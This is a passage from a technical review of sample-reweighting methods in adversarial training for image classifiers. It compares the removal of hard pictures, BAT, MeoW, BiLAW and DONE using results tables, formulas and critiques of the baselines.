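where p_k is the share of test points from group k and Z is a standard normal variable. The factor g(r_l) reflects how closely the classifier's direction matches η. It rises with r_l, so easier training points give a lower error.

Suppose g is 0.9 after training on easy points and 0.6 after training on hard ones, and every test point has r = 3. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 3.6%. With ε = 1, they are 4.5% and 21.2%, so the gap grows from about 3 percentage points to about 17. According to a corollary in the paper, the gap always grows with ε. But the formula implies that it must eventually shrink, because a large enough attack pushes both errors towards 100%.

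The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of image training:

- The attack limits the total length of the change, not the change to each pixel.
- A linear boundary can separate the training points even under attack.
- The number of dimensions exceeds 10n log n + n − 1. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, that allows at most 70 training pictures.
- Every group shares the direction η, so a hard example carries the same evidence as an easy one, only more faintly.

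The shared direction matters most because it excludes the atypical pictures that Xu and colleagues studied, which have features that typical pictures lack and can therefore teach the network something new. In the linear model, hard examples are worse for clean accuracy too. The theorem compares training on one group with training on another, so it doesn't show that removing hard examples from a mixture would help.

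For general networks, Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input. Once a network fits its attacked training examples closely, the bound rises with ε and with how uncertain the labels are. A high constant leaves room for successful attacks but doesn't guarantee them. For a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, the group estimated the constant at about 145,000 after training on the easiest 10,000 pictures and 5.7 million after training on the hardest. These estimates are upper bounds on the constant, so they are consistent with the theorem but don't directly test it.

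### Removing the hardest pictures

Lee and colleagues tested the extreme case, a weight of 0. They removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used standard AT on the rest.

| Pictures removed | Clean | Robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The easiest pictures mattered for robustness but not for clean accuracy. This is a problem for methods such as GAIRAT, which give safe pictures almost no weight. The hardest pictures raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Discarding them narrows the gap between the two accuracies, but more than half of the narrowing comes from lower clean accuracy.

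This is also a poor tradeoff. With the same network and attack, TRADES reached 85.66% clean and 54.08% robust accuracy on the full training set, both higher than standard adversarial training achieved without the hardest images.

Lee and colleagues trained on all the pictures for the first 90 of 110 epochs, then dropped the hardest ones, trying shares of up to 35%. Robust accuracy improved as the share rose to about 20% and declined beyond that. The results for removing the hardest 10% show that the benefit also depends on ε.

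| Method | ε | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 8/255 | −0.75 | +0.76 |
| Standard AT | 4/255 | −0.54 | +0.68 |
| Standard AT | 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.34 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | −1.59 | +0.56 |
| TRADES | 4/255 | −1.24 | −0.18 |
| TRADES | 2/255 | −1.24 | −0.60 |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, removing hard images lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The best share to remove therefore depends on the setting, and Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to find. They softened the labels of hard images instead.

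Another test kept the 5,000 hardest pictures but gave them random labels. These results come from the end of training.

| The 5,000 hardest pictures | AT, clean | AT, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 86.82% | 46.07% | 84.83% | 46.69% |
| Given random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 82.11% | 46.15% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% | 84.71% | 48.78% |

Leaving these pictures out of training gave better robust accuracy than including them with either correct or random labels, and the correct labels were hardly better than the random ones. The correct labels did clearly help clean accuracy.

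Removing the pictures raised standard AT's robust accuracy by 2.7 points here. Removing the same share raised it by 0.76 points in the earlier test, which used the best network saved during training. The earlier test also began removing pictures later, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the larger gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping can also prevent.

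### Robust, non-robust and memorised features

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a model of three kinds of feature. The label y is +1 or −1, and a normal picture has:

- one robust feature with mean ηy, where η is now a positive number;
- many non-robust features with the smaller mean βηy, where β is between 0 and 1;
- a memorisation feature that is always 0.

The robust and non-robust features have noise of size 1, and an attacker can shift each feature by ε, which lies between βη and η. With η = 1, β = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, an attack on a picture with label +1 lowers the mean of the robust feature from 1 to 0.5 and the mean of a non-robust feature from 0.25 to −0.25, which points to the wrong class.

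A hard picture has no robust feature, only non-robust features and a noisy memorisation feature whose mean is ηy in training but βηy on new pictures. The memorisation feature seems reliable during training. On a new picture, it still helps a little without an attack, but an attack can reverse it.

Adversarial training on m normal and n hard pictures gives the non-robust features no weight and weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard pictures lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test pictures. On hard test pictures, it raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. Overall, robust accuracy therefore falls, while clean accuracy rises as long as n³ ≤ βm³. If 10,000 of 50,000 pictures are hard, n/m is 1/4, so clean accuracy rises for any β of at least 1/64. This matches the results of removing 10,000 pictures at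 8/255.

The proofs, however, depend on a fixed bias, a constant added to the classifier's score that favours one class. Without it, changing the weight on the robust feature only rescales the score of a normal picture, which doesn't change the decision. With η = 1 and no bias, clean accuracy on normal pictures is 84.1% however many hard pictures there are. With a bias of 0.5, it is 81.2% with no hard pictures, 81.1% when a fifth of the pictures are hard and 78.6% when half are. The two classes in the model are mirror images and equally common, so a well-fitted classifier would have no bias, and the harm from hard pictures would disappear.

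Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that hard pictures have no robust features. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest pictures had a robust accuracy of 0% on them, while a network trained with them reached up to 100%. Networks often classified easy pictures correctly even without training on them. But Lee and colleagues had chosen the hard pictures because networks kept getting them wrong, so the selection partly explains the failure.

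The model also explains why the benefit fades at a small ε. When ε is below βη, an attack can no longer reverse the non-robust features, so hard pictures provide useful evidence. The model doesn't explain why robust accuracy falls after the first 20% of pictures are removed. Lee and colleagues suggest that real pictures don't divide neatly into normal and hard.

### Are hard, atypical and mislabelled pictures the same?

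The memorisation value and the difficulty measures can disagree about a picture, as four invented cases show.

| Picture | Correct when trained on | Correct when left out | Memorisation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Cat of a rare breed | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 90% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Blurred cat that networks never fit | 3% | 2% | 0.01 |

The rare-breed picture and the mislabelled picture both get high memorisation values, although the mislabelled one teaches the network something false. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that atypical pictures cannot be statistically distinguished from mislabelled ones. The blurred cat counts as typical by their cut-off, but a measure based on loss would rank it among the hardest. The memorisation values also come from ordinary training, while Liu and colleagues measure difficulty under attack.

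The sets of hard and atypical examples also differ in size. A little over 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are atypical, so at most slightly more than half of the 10,000 hardest can be atypical. On CIFAR-100, over 40% are atypical, so many of them must fall outside the hardest fifth.

Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and wrongly labelled pictures among the hardest in CIFAR-10, but wrong labels can't account for most of them. If most were wrongly labelled, keeping the 5,000 hardest pictures should have lowered clean accuracy, as random labels did, but it raised it by 0.8 points with standard AT. Correcting or removing wrong labels would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

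The difference between hard and vulnerable pictures may help reconcile these findings with the success of ARoW, which penalizes vulnerable pictures more strongly. Lee and colleagues select hard pictures, which the network often gets wrong. Many vulnerable pictures are ones that it gets right until someone attacks them, and the earlier comparison of penalties suggested that these deserve the most emphasis. A rule based only on adversarial loss can't reliably tell the two kinds apart, because both can have a high loss under attack.

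## Giving hard and atypical examples less weight

Training without the hardest pictures raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Giving them a small weight is a milder measure, because the network still trains on them but they have less influence on each update. Wang and Liu note that a number of studies blame the accuracy lost in adversarial training on networks learning hard adversarial examples too little. The three methods in this section start from the opposite view:

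- Benign Adversarial Training gives less weight to atypical pictures that the network misclassifies under attack.
- A rule by Liu and colleagues weights each picture by the probability that the network gives its correct label under attack.
- MeoW, short for "memorization weights", gives atypical pictures less weight in the adversarial part of the loss and more in the clean part.

Benign Adversarial Training and MeoW both improved clean accuracy without reducing robustness under AutoAttack in their designers' own tests. But both methods can also add a new term to the loss, so reweighting may explain only part of the gains.

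### How much pull do hard pictures have under attack?

An attack increases the influence of hard pictures on training by more than that of easy ones. Lee and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class model in which a picture's influence is about 1 − σ(d), where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the picture's distance from the decision boundary. An attack shortens this distance by ε. Without an attack, a hard picture with d = 1 has an influence of 0.27, and an easy one with d = 4 has an influence of 0.02. With ε = 1, these rise to 0.50 and 0.05, so the difference grows from 0.25 to 0.45.

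The theorem is a weak argument for reweighting because it concerns the difference between the pulls, not their ratio. In this example, the hard picture's share of the total pull falls from 94% to 91%. Measurements on CIFAR-10 are more persuasive. As Lee and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 hardest training pictures rose considerably, while the average error on the 10,000 easiest stayed small.

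### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) to keep the atypical pictures that help clean accuracy and limit the influence of those that resemble another class. They identify the harmful ones by a "poisoning score" q, the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class under attack. The weight of picture i is

$$\omega_i=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha q_i} & \text{if the picture is atypical and misclassified under attack}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

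A picture counts as atypical if its memorisation value is above a threshold. α sets how quickly the weight falls as q grows. The program divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights. The table shows the weights of four invented pictures before this division.

| Picture under attack | Correct class | q | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, misclassified | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
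| Atypical, classified correctly | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Atypical, narrowly misclassified | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Atypical, confidently misclassified | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

These weights vary far less than GAIRAT's. Since q can't exceed 1, no weight falls below 0.37 with α = 1 or 0.14 with α = 2. The rule slows memorisation but doesn't prevent it, because q falls as the network learns an atypical picture. The picture's weight therefore rises, returning to 1 once the network classifies the attacked version correctly.

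The rule does not reduce the weight of pictures that are hard but typical. The blurred cat from the earlier example has a low memorisation value, so it keeps its full weight. Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, BAT reduces the weight of the mislabelled cat.

BAT also adds a discrimination loss, because Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on typical pictures drops slightly late in training even when the training set has no atypical pictures. This loss applies only to typical pictures and makes the network's internal representations more similar within a class and less similar between classes. Its strength, β, is 0.2 in the main experiments.

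### What BAT gains

The main test used CIFAR-100, which has a large share of atypical pictures. The results are for a ResNet-18.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, most robust checkpoint | 56.9% | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| AT, best clean checkpoint | 57.8% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 26.9% | 23.9% |
| MART | 51.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% |
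| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 24.0% |

With α = 1, BAT was 2.6 points more accurate than AT on clean examples and 0.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack at its most robust checkpoint. The gap between the two accuracies widened from 33.3 to 35.2 points because clean accuracy rose more, so the gap alone is a poor measure of a method.

Giving atypical pictures less weight raised clean accuracy on atypical test pictures from 29.5% to 36.3%. This is because AT reaches its most robust checkpoint before it has fitted many atypical pictures, while BAT loses little robustness late in training, so it can continue to the end and fit more of them.

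The comparison somewhat favours BAT because Xu and colleagues chose the best α and β for their own method but used the original papers' settings for the other methods. Their GAIRAT result is also unusual, at 23.8% under AutoAttack, slightly above AT, whereas Yang and colleagues found GAIRAT more than four points below AT on the same dataset.

BAT's gains look larger on a WideResNet-28-10, where clean accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.0% and AutoAttack accuracy from 22.5% to 24.8%, but the AT baseline is probably too weak. Its accuracy under PGD was only 24.7%, lower than the much smaller ResNet-18's, and the same figures appear for its most robust checkpoint and its best clean one. Robust overfitting may therefore have already lowered the baseline's robustness, which would exaggerate BAT's lead.

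Xu and colleagues also tested BAT on the first 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with ε = 4/255. On a ResNet-32, clean accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.4% and AutoAttack accuracy from 29.8% to 32.4%. BAT's accuracy under CW was lower, at 31.8%, which is surprising because AutoAttack is normally the harder test.

### Weights or discrimination loss?

Xu and colleagues tested BAT's two parts separately and together, using sixteen combinations of α and β. They concluded that both parts help and that too much of either lowers clean accuracy. But they plotted the results without listing the accuracies, so it's hard to tell how much each part contributes.

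The two BAT settings in the table above give a partial answer because they use the same discrimination loss with different weights. Raising α from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy on typical test pictures from 58.8% to 60.3% and lowered clean accuracy on atypical ones from 36.3% to 33.1%, as expected from smaller weights on atypical pictures. Over the whole test set, however, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3.

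Clean accuracy on typical pictures was 92.3% with both weight settings, compared with 90.6% for AT at its most robust checkpoint. The discrimination loss may be responsible for much of this gain, since it acts only on typical pictures and changing the weights did not affect this accuracy.

### Weighting by the probability of the correct label

Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no memorisation values. Each picture's weight is the probability that the network gives its correct label under attack:

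$$\omega_i=p_{y_i}(\tilde x_i)$$

The program divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights. The rule adds almost no computation because training already computes the probability it uses. The next table shows the rule applied to the four-picture batch from the first section, with the weights rescaled to average 1.

| Picture | Probability of correct class | Weight | Share of pull, equal weights | Share of pull, this rule |
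|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1.82 | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| B | 0.55 | 1.22 | 20.5% | 34.2% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.67 | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| D | 0.14 | 0.30 | 39.4% | 16.2% |

Picture A has the largest weight, but picture B has the most influence on the update. If the weight is held fixed during each update, a picture's influence is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5. The rule therefore favours pictures of medium difficulty, and a picture with a probability of 1% has as little influence as one with 99%.

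The rule also gives little weight to vulnerable pictures, although the earlier comparison of TRADES penalties suggested that these need the most emphasis. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.20, the weight is only 0.20.

### Results in fast training and fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues first tested the weights in fast adversarial training, which saves computation. The version they used stores the attack's change to each picture and starts from it in the next epoch, so each update needs only one new attack step. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34 trained for 38 epochs, the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%.

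The baseline figure comes from RobustBench, not from a new run, so small differences in training could explain part of the 1.67-point gain. Liu and colleagues also didn't use a validation set to choose the best checkpoint. They report that the weights reduce robust overfitting, and early stopping might have provided some of the same benefit. Replacing the fixed labels with ones that adapt to the network's predictions had a much larger effect and raised accuracy to 51.17%.

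In the second test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had already gone through adversarial training, which means they trained them further at a low learning rate. Half of each batch came from the original training set and half from a large set of extra pictures. They tried the weights alone, a TRADES-style consistency penalty alone, and both together. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

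| Dataset and epochs | AT | Weights | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | 54.11% | 54.69% | 54.73% | 54.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 epochs | 55.49% | 56.41% | 56.55% | 56.99% |
| SVHN, 1 epoch | 70.81% | 70.83% | 72.29% | 72.53% |
| SVHN, 5 epochs | 72.18% | 72.72% | 73.17% | 73.35% |

The weights alone raised accuracy by 0.02 to 0.92 points. The penalty alone raised it more in every row, and adding the weights to the penalty changed accuracy by −0.04 to 0.44 points. The effect of the weights is small, and this experiment isolates it better than the BAT tests do.

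Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may also come from giving mislabelled pictures less weight. A machine labelled the 500,000 extra CIFAR-10 pictures, and the rule would reduce the influence of wrong labels because the network is likely to give them a low probability. The extra SVHN pictures are part of that dataset and somewhat easier than the rest, so there is less for reweighting to correct.

For both sets of experiments, the 2021 version of the paper reports AutoAttack accuracy but not clean accuracy, so it can't show whether the weights improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy or only exchange one for the other. The weights plausibly lower clean accuracy, since removing hard pictures altogether does.

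Liu and colleagues also point to self-adaptive training, an earlier method that reduces robust overfitting. It gradually changes each picture's label to match the network's predictions and weights the picture by the largest probability in the new label. In their run, the average weight was about 0.4 for the hardest tenth of the training pictures and close to 1 for the easiest tenth. But because the method also changes the labels, it is hard to tell how much the weights contribute to its success.

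### MeoW: prototypes of common pictures

Both BAT and the rule of Liu and colleagues use a single weight for each picture. *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Hong and Zhao, 2023) uses two. Its method, MeoW, gives atypical pictures more weight in the clean loss and less in the adversarial loss, because fitting them helps clean accuracy but not robustness.

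During training, MeoW estimates how typical a picture is instead of calculating memorisation values. It keeps a codebook of 2,048 prototypes, which are points in the space of the network's internal features. These features are the numbers that the last layer turns into class scores. For each picture used to update the codebook, the program moves the nearest prototype closer to the picture's features. As a result, prototypes move towards common kinds of picture, while rare kinds tend to remain far from any prototype. These updates don't change the network, and the extra work adds about 0.01 seconds to a batch that takes 0.6 to 1.1 seconds.

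If d is the distance from a picture's features to the nearest prototype, the two weights are

$$w^-=e^{-d/T},\qquad w^+=e^{d/T}$$

with T = 10. The AT version of the loss for one picture is

$$0.2\,w^+(x)\,L(\theta,x,y)+0.8\,w^-(\tilde x)\,L(\theta,\tilde x,y)$$

and the TRADES version is

$$w^+(x)\,L(\theta,x,y)+6\,w^-(\tilde x)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The program measures d separately for the clean picture x and the attacked picture x̃. The table shows the factor on each part of the loss when the two distances are equal.

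| Distance | AT version, clean | AT version, adversarial | TRADES version, clean | TRADES version, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 2.72 | 2.21 |

In the TRADES version of MeoW, the penalty factor is six times the clean factor for a picture at a prototype but smaller than the clean factor at a distance of 10 from it. MeoW therefore sets a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for each picture. MAIL-TRADES and ARoW do this too, but they weight robustness most heavily on pictures that the model classifies badly under attack, rather than on pictures that resemble many others.

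MeoW treats a picture as typical if it is close to a prototype in its codebook, but only misclassified pictures update the codebook. The prototypes therefore represent common kinds of mistake, and a picture close to one may be both common and difficult. Still, the CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest weights in the paper show clear objects against simple backgrounds, and those with the lowest include unusually coloured frogs and trucks that look like toys.

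### MeoW's results

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-34-10, with five runs per method.

| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07% | 55.72% | 52.51% |
| GAIRAT | 86.20% | 57.46% | 41.39% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.98% | 57.51% | 47.29% |
| MeoW-AT | 87.03% | 57.73% | 53.92% |
| TRADES | 84.37% | 55.93% | 53.00% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.05% | 57.74% | 52.81% |
| MeoW-TRADES | 85.07% | 58.72% | 55.60% |

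Both versions of MeoW improved clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. MeoW-AT gained about one point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. MeoW-TRADES gained 0.7 and 2.6 points, which narrowed the gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy from 31.4 to 29.5 points.

MeoW-AT shows no sign of the gradient masking that affected GAIRAT. Moving from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for MeoW-AT and 3.2 for AT, compared with 16 for GAIRAT.

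MeoW also improved three other methods, though by less than it improved TRADES. With friendly adversarial training, it added 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points under AutoAttack. With robust self-training, it added 0.3 and 1.3. With adversarial weight perturbation, which also adversarially perturbs the network's parameters during training, it added 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy, the smallest robust gain.

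### Where do MeoW's gains come from?

MeoW-AT includes a loss on clean images, which standard AT lacks, and this loss might raise clean accuracy even if every image had the same weight. AT with an unweighted clean loss would be the obvious control, but the main paper doesn't include it, and the tests of the loss settings are in an appendix.

The added clean loss can't explain all of MeoW's gains, though. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, MeoW-AT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.03 points at the best checkpoint but raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.81% to 55.07%. MeoW also improved TRADES, which already has a clean loss.

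In the TRADES version, the weights favor clean accuracy. Distances can't be negative, so w⁺ is never below 1 and w⁻ is never above 1. The formulas as printed don't rescale the weights, so MeoW strengthens the clean loss and weakens the penalty for practically every picture, much as a lower penalty factor would. This could explain the higher clean accuracy but not easily the higher robust accuracy, because a weaker penalty normally makes a network less robust. The robust gain is therefore better evidence than the clean gain that it matters which pictures receive the smaller weights.

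Less robust overfitting probably accounts for part of that gain. The following results are for the PreActResNet-18 under PGD-20.

| Dataset | AT, best | AT, last | MeoW-AT, best | MeoW-AT, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.81% | 45.30% | 55.07% | 54.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.09% | 21.97% | 30.47% | 30.09% |
| SVHN | 54.51% | 45.39% | 59.49% | 57.23% |

On CIFAR-10, AT lost 7.5 points between its best and last checkpoints, while MeoW-AT lost only 0.5. MeoW-AT led by 9.3 points at the end of training, but by only 2.3 when each method used its best checkpoint. Early stopping can therefore achieve all but 2.3 points of the larger gain.

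It's also unclear whether the two opposite weights work as intended. If they do, most of the extra clean accuracy should be on atypical test pictures. Zhang and colleagues (2023) don't report accuracy on those pictures separately, although Xu and colleagues did for BAT. The main results also don't include training with w⁻ alone, which would show whether the adversarial loss benefits from smaller weights without the extra emphasis on clean pictures.

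All the results for these three methods come from the groups that proposed them. Outside tests exposed GAIRAT's weakness, but BAT and MeoW have an advantage because their designers already used AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues returned to the problem of hard images in 2025 and softened the labels instead of reducing the weights.

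## Weights learned by optimisation, for the worst case, or by class

The weighting rules above fix in advance whether hard pictures count for more or for less. In other methods, training determines more of the weighting. BiLAW learns a weighting rule from held-out pictures, DONE gives each picture the weight it would have in the worst case, and class-level methods adjust one weight for each class. Only BiLAW could learn to favour either hard or safe pictures, and it favoured hard ones. Under AutoAttack, the gains in average accuracy are small, but some class-level methods make robustness much more even across classes.

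### Learning the weight function

In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) train the classifier together with a second network, which has one hidden layer of 128 units and computes each image's weight from its multi-class margin. They call the method BiLAW, for bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting.

MAIL's margin compares the correct class only with its closest rival, while the multi-class margin keeps the differences between the correct class and every class. If the network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for bird, the multi-class margin is (0, 0.1, 0.4) and MAIL's is 0.1. Holtz and colleagues keep all the differences because attacks often push a picture into a class other than the closest rival.

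With μ for the parameters of the small network ω, and Δᵢ for the multi-class margin of picture i, the two levels of the problem are

$$\theta^*(\mu)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\omega_\mu(\Delta_i)\,L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i),\qquad \mu^*=\arg\min_\mu L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\mu)\big)$$

The classifier is trained to minimise the weighted loss on attacked training pictures. The weight function is trained to minimise L_val, the classifier's unweighted loss on attacked versions of 1,000 validation pictures held out of the training set.

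Solving this exactly would mean training a new classifier for every candidate weight function. BiLAW looks only one update ahead instead:

1. It makes a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. It measures the trial classifier's loss on attacked validation pictures and adjusts the weight function to reduce that loss.
3. It discards the trial, recalculates the weights and updates the original classifier with them.

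The adjustment in step 2 depends on how the validation loss responds to each picture's weight:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta)}{\partial w_i}=-\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta)\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here θ̃ is the trial classifier and β is the size of its training step. If a picture's gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient, a larger weight on that picture lowers the validation loss. Suppose the classifier has two parameters and the validation gradient is (1, 0.5). A training picture with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 2.5 with the validation gradient, so its weight should rise. One with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −0.5, so its weight should fall. The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the accompanying description matches the one given here. *Deep Bilevel Learning* (2018) had already used agreement between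 gradients to weight training data and reduce ordinary overfitting.

### The learned function favours hard pictures

The learned weights are high for pictures near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, and low for those safely on the correct side. They correlate with GAIRAT's weights and more clearly with MAIL's. Pictures of birds and cats often get large weights, while those of ships and cars tend to get small ones. Some of the pictures with high weights are almost impossible for people to identify.

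This is evidence for favouring hard pictures, but the method is biased towards them. The product in the formula depends on the direction of a picture's gradient but also grows with its size, and hard pictures have larger gradients. If pictures A and D from the earlier batch example had gradients in the same direction, D's product would be almost five times as large as A's.

Looking one update ahead also misses delayed harm, because a hard image can reduce the validation loss at the next step and still contribute to robust overfitting later.

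The learned weighting rule may also depend on which held-out pictures make up the validation set. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024), which studies learned weights in ordinary training, describes the validation set as a target because training examples that resemble it gain weight.

### BiLAW's accuracy and cost

The main results for CIFAR-10 come from a WideResNet-32-10. The TRADES factor is the strength of its penalty, 1/λ.

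| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Gradient agreement used directly as the weight | 86.6% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| TRADES, factor 6 | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| TRADES, factor 5 | 86.9% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| BiLAW-TRADES, factor 6 | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

BiLAW's accuracy was 1.5 points higher than AT's on clean images and 3.4 points higher under AutoAttack. Some of that lead may come from early stopping, since Holtz and colleagues held out another 1,000 training images to decide when to stop BiLAW but trained the other methods on the full training set.

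On CIFAR-10, BiLAW-TRADES's four-point lead over TRADES in clean accuracy nearly disappears when TRADES uses a factor of 5, as an appendix shows. BiLAW-TRADES still leads by 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but the test used only 1,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, BiLAW-TRADES reached 62.8% clean and 27.2% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 56.5% and 26.9% for TRADES with a factor of 6. This comparison doesn't include TRADES with a factor of 5, so the much better trade-off may reflect the choice of factor.

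Using gradient agreement as the weight, without the small network, lowered AutoAttack accuracy to five points below AT. A held-out set doesn't protect against gradient masking if it is attacked with PGD, as in training, because anything that merely hinders PGD also lowers the validation loss.

Training took 104.2 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Using a one-step attack instead of PGD to update the weight function cut this to 40.1 hours and lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.3 points. Holtz and colleagues also reused a weight function trained alongside a much smaller classifier. The wide network then reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 56.2% accuracy under PGD, with about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

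### Weights for the worst case

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, replace the validation set with a second adversary. PGD chooses the worst change to each picture, and the new adversary chooses the worst weights for the whole training set. This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the least favourable mix of data within some limit. The objective of their method, DONE, is

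$$\min_\theta\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_iL_i(\theta)-r\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\log(Mw_i),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1$$

where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on picture i and M is the number of pictures. The second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights, so r sets the price of departing from equality. Without this penalty, the adversary would put all the weight on the picture with the highest loss.

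At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one picture to another can't raise the objective, so its derivative, Lᵢ − r log(Mwᵢ) − r, must be the same for every picture. Solving for the weights gives

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/r}}$$

The table applies this formula to the four-picture batch from the first section.

| Picture | Loss | Weight, r = 10 | Weight, r = 1 | Weight, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
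| A | 0.2 | 23.0% | 8.9% | 0.000002% |
| B | 0.6 | 24.0% | 13.2% | 0.00008% |
| C | 1.2 | 25.4% | 24.1% | 0.03% |
| D | 2.0 | 27.6% | 53.7% | 99.97% |

Sow and colleagues train for 60 epochs, starting with r = 10 and lowering it to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50. The weights are therefore nearly equal at first and extremely uneven by the end. In the last phase, picture D gets 66 million times the weight of picture A, while GAIRAT's largest ratio is about 22,000.

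With cross-entropy, r = 1 makes the weight proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Liu and colleagues do the opposite and weight each picture by p. DONE provides no evidence about which direction is better, because maximising over the weights always favours high losses.

### What DONE gains

The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18. The three versions of DONE differ in how they compute the attack during training. The weakest 30% of classes are the three with the lowest robust accuracy.

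| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest 30% of classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 82.10% | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
| DONE, plain gradient steps | 82.91% | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |
| DONE, PGD steps | 81.68% | 58.71% | 40.27% | 44.41% |
| DONE, Adam steps | 82.25% | 58.51% | 40.36% | 44.20% |

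Sow and colleagues report that DONE's accuracy under PGD is about 3.5 points higher than that of MAIL, the best earlier method in their test, and more than nine points higher than AT's. Under AutoAttack, DONE ranges from one point below AT to 0.4 points above it. Every version of DONE has clean accuracy within a point of AT's.

DONE's accuracy on the weakest classes is about 12 points higher than AT's, but this gain was measured only with PGD. DONE's overall accuracy falls by 12 to 14 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while AT's falls by four. Much of the gain may therefore disappear under AutoAttack.

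DONE does better than GAIRAT under AutoAttack even though DONE's final weights are steeper. This may be because these weights apply for only the last ten epochs. DONE also divides by a running average over recent batches, so a batch of safe images produces a small update, whereas in GAIRAT such a batch keeps its full influence.

The results on SVHN are better. The Adam version raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.27% to 49.13% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

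The weights add almost no computation because training already calculates the losses. The full method also accounts for how the attack changes as the network's parameters change, which takes an extra gradient calculation at each update. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same exponential weighting to language models. It reweights the adversarial loss but not the loss on harmless requests.

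### One weight for each class

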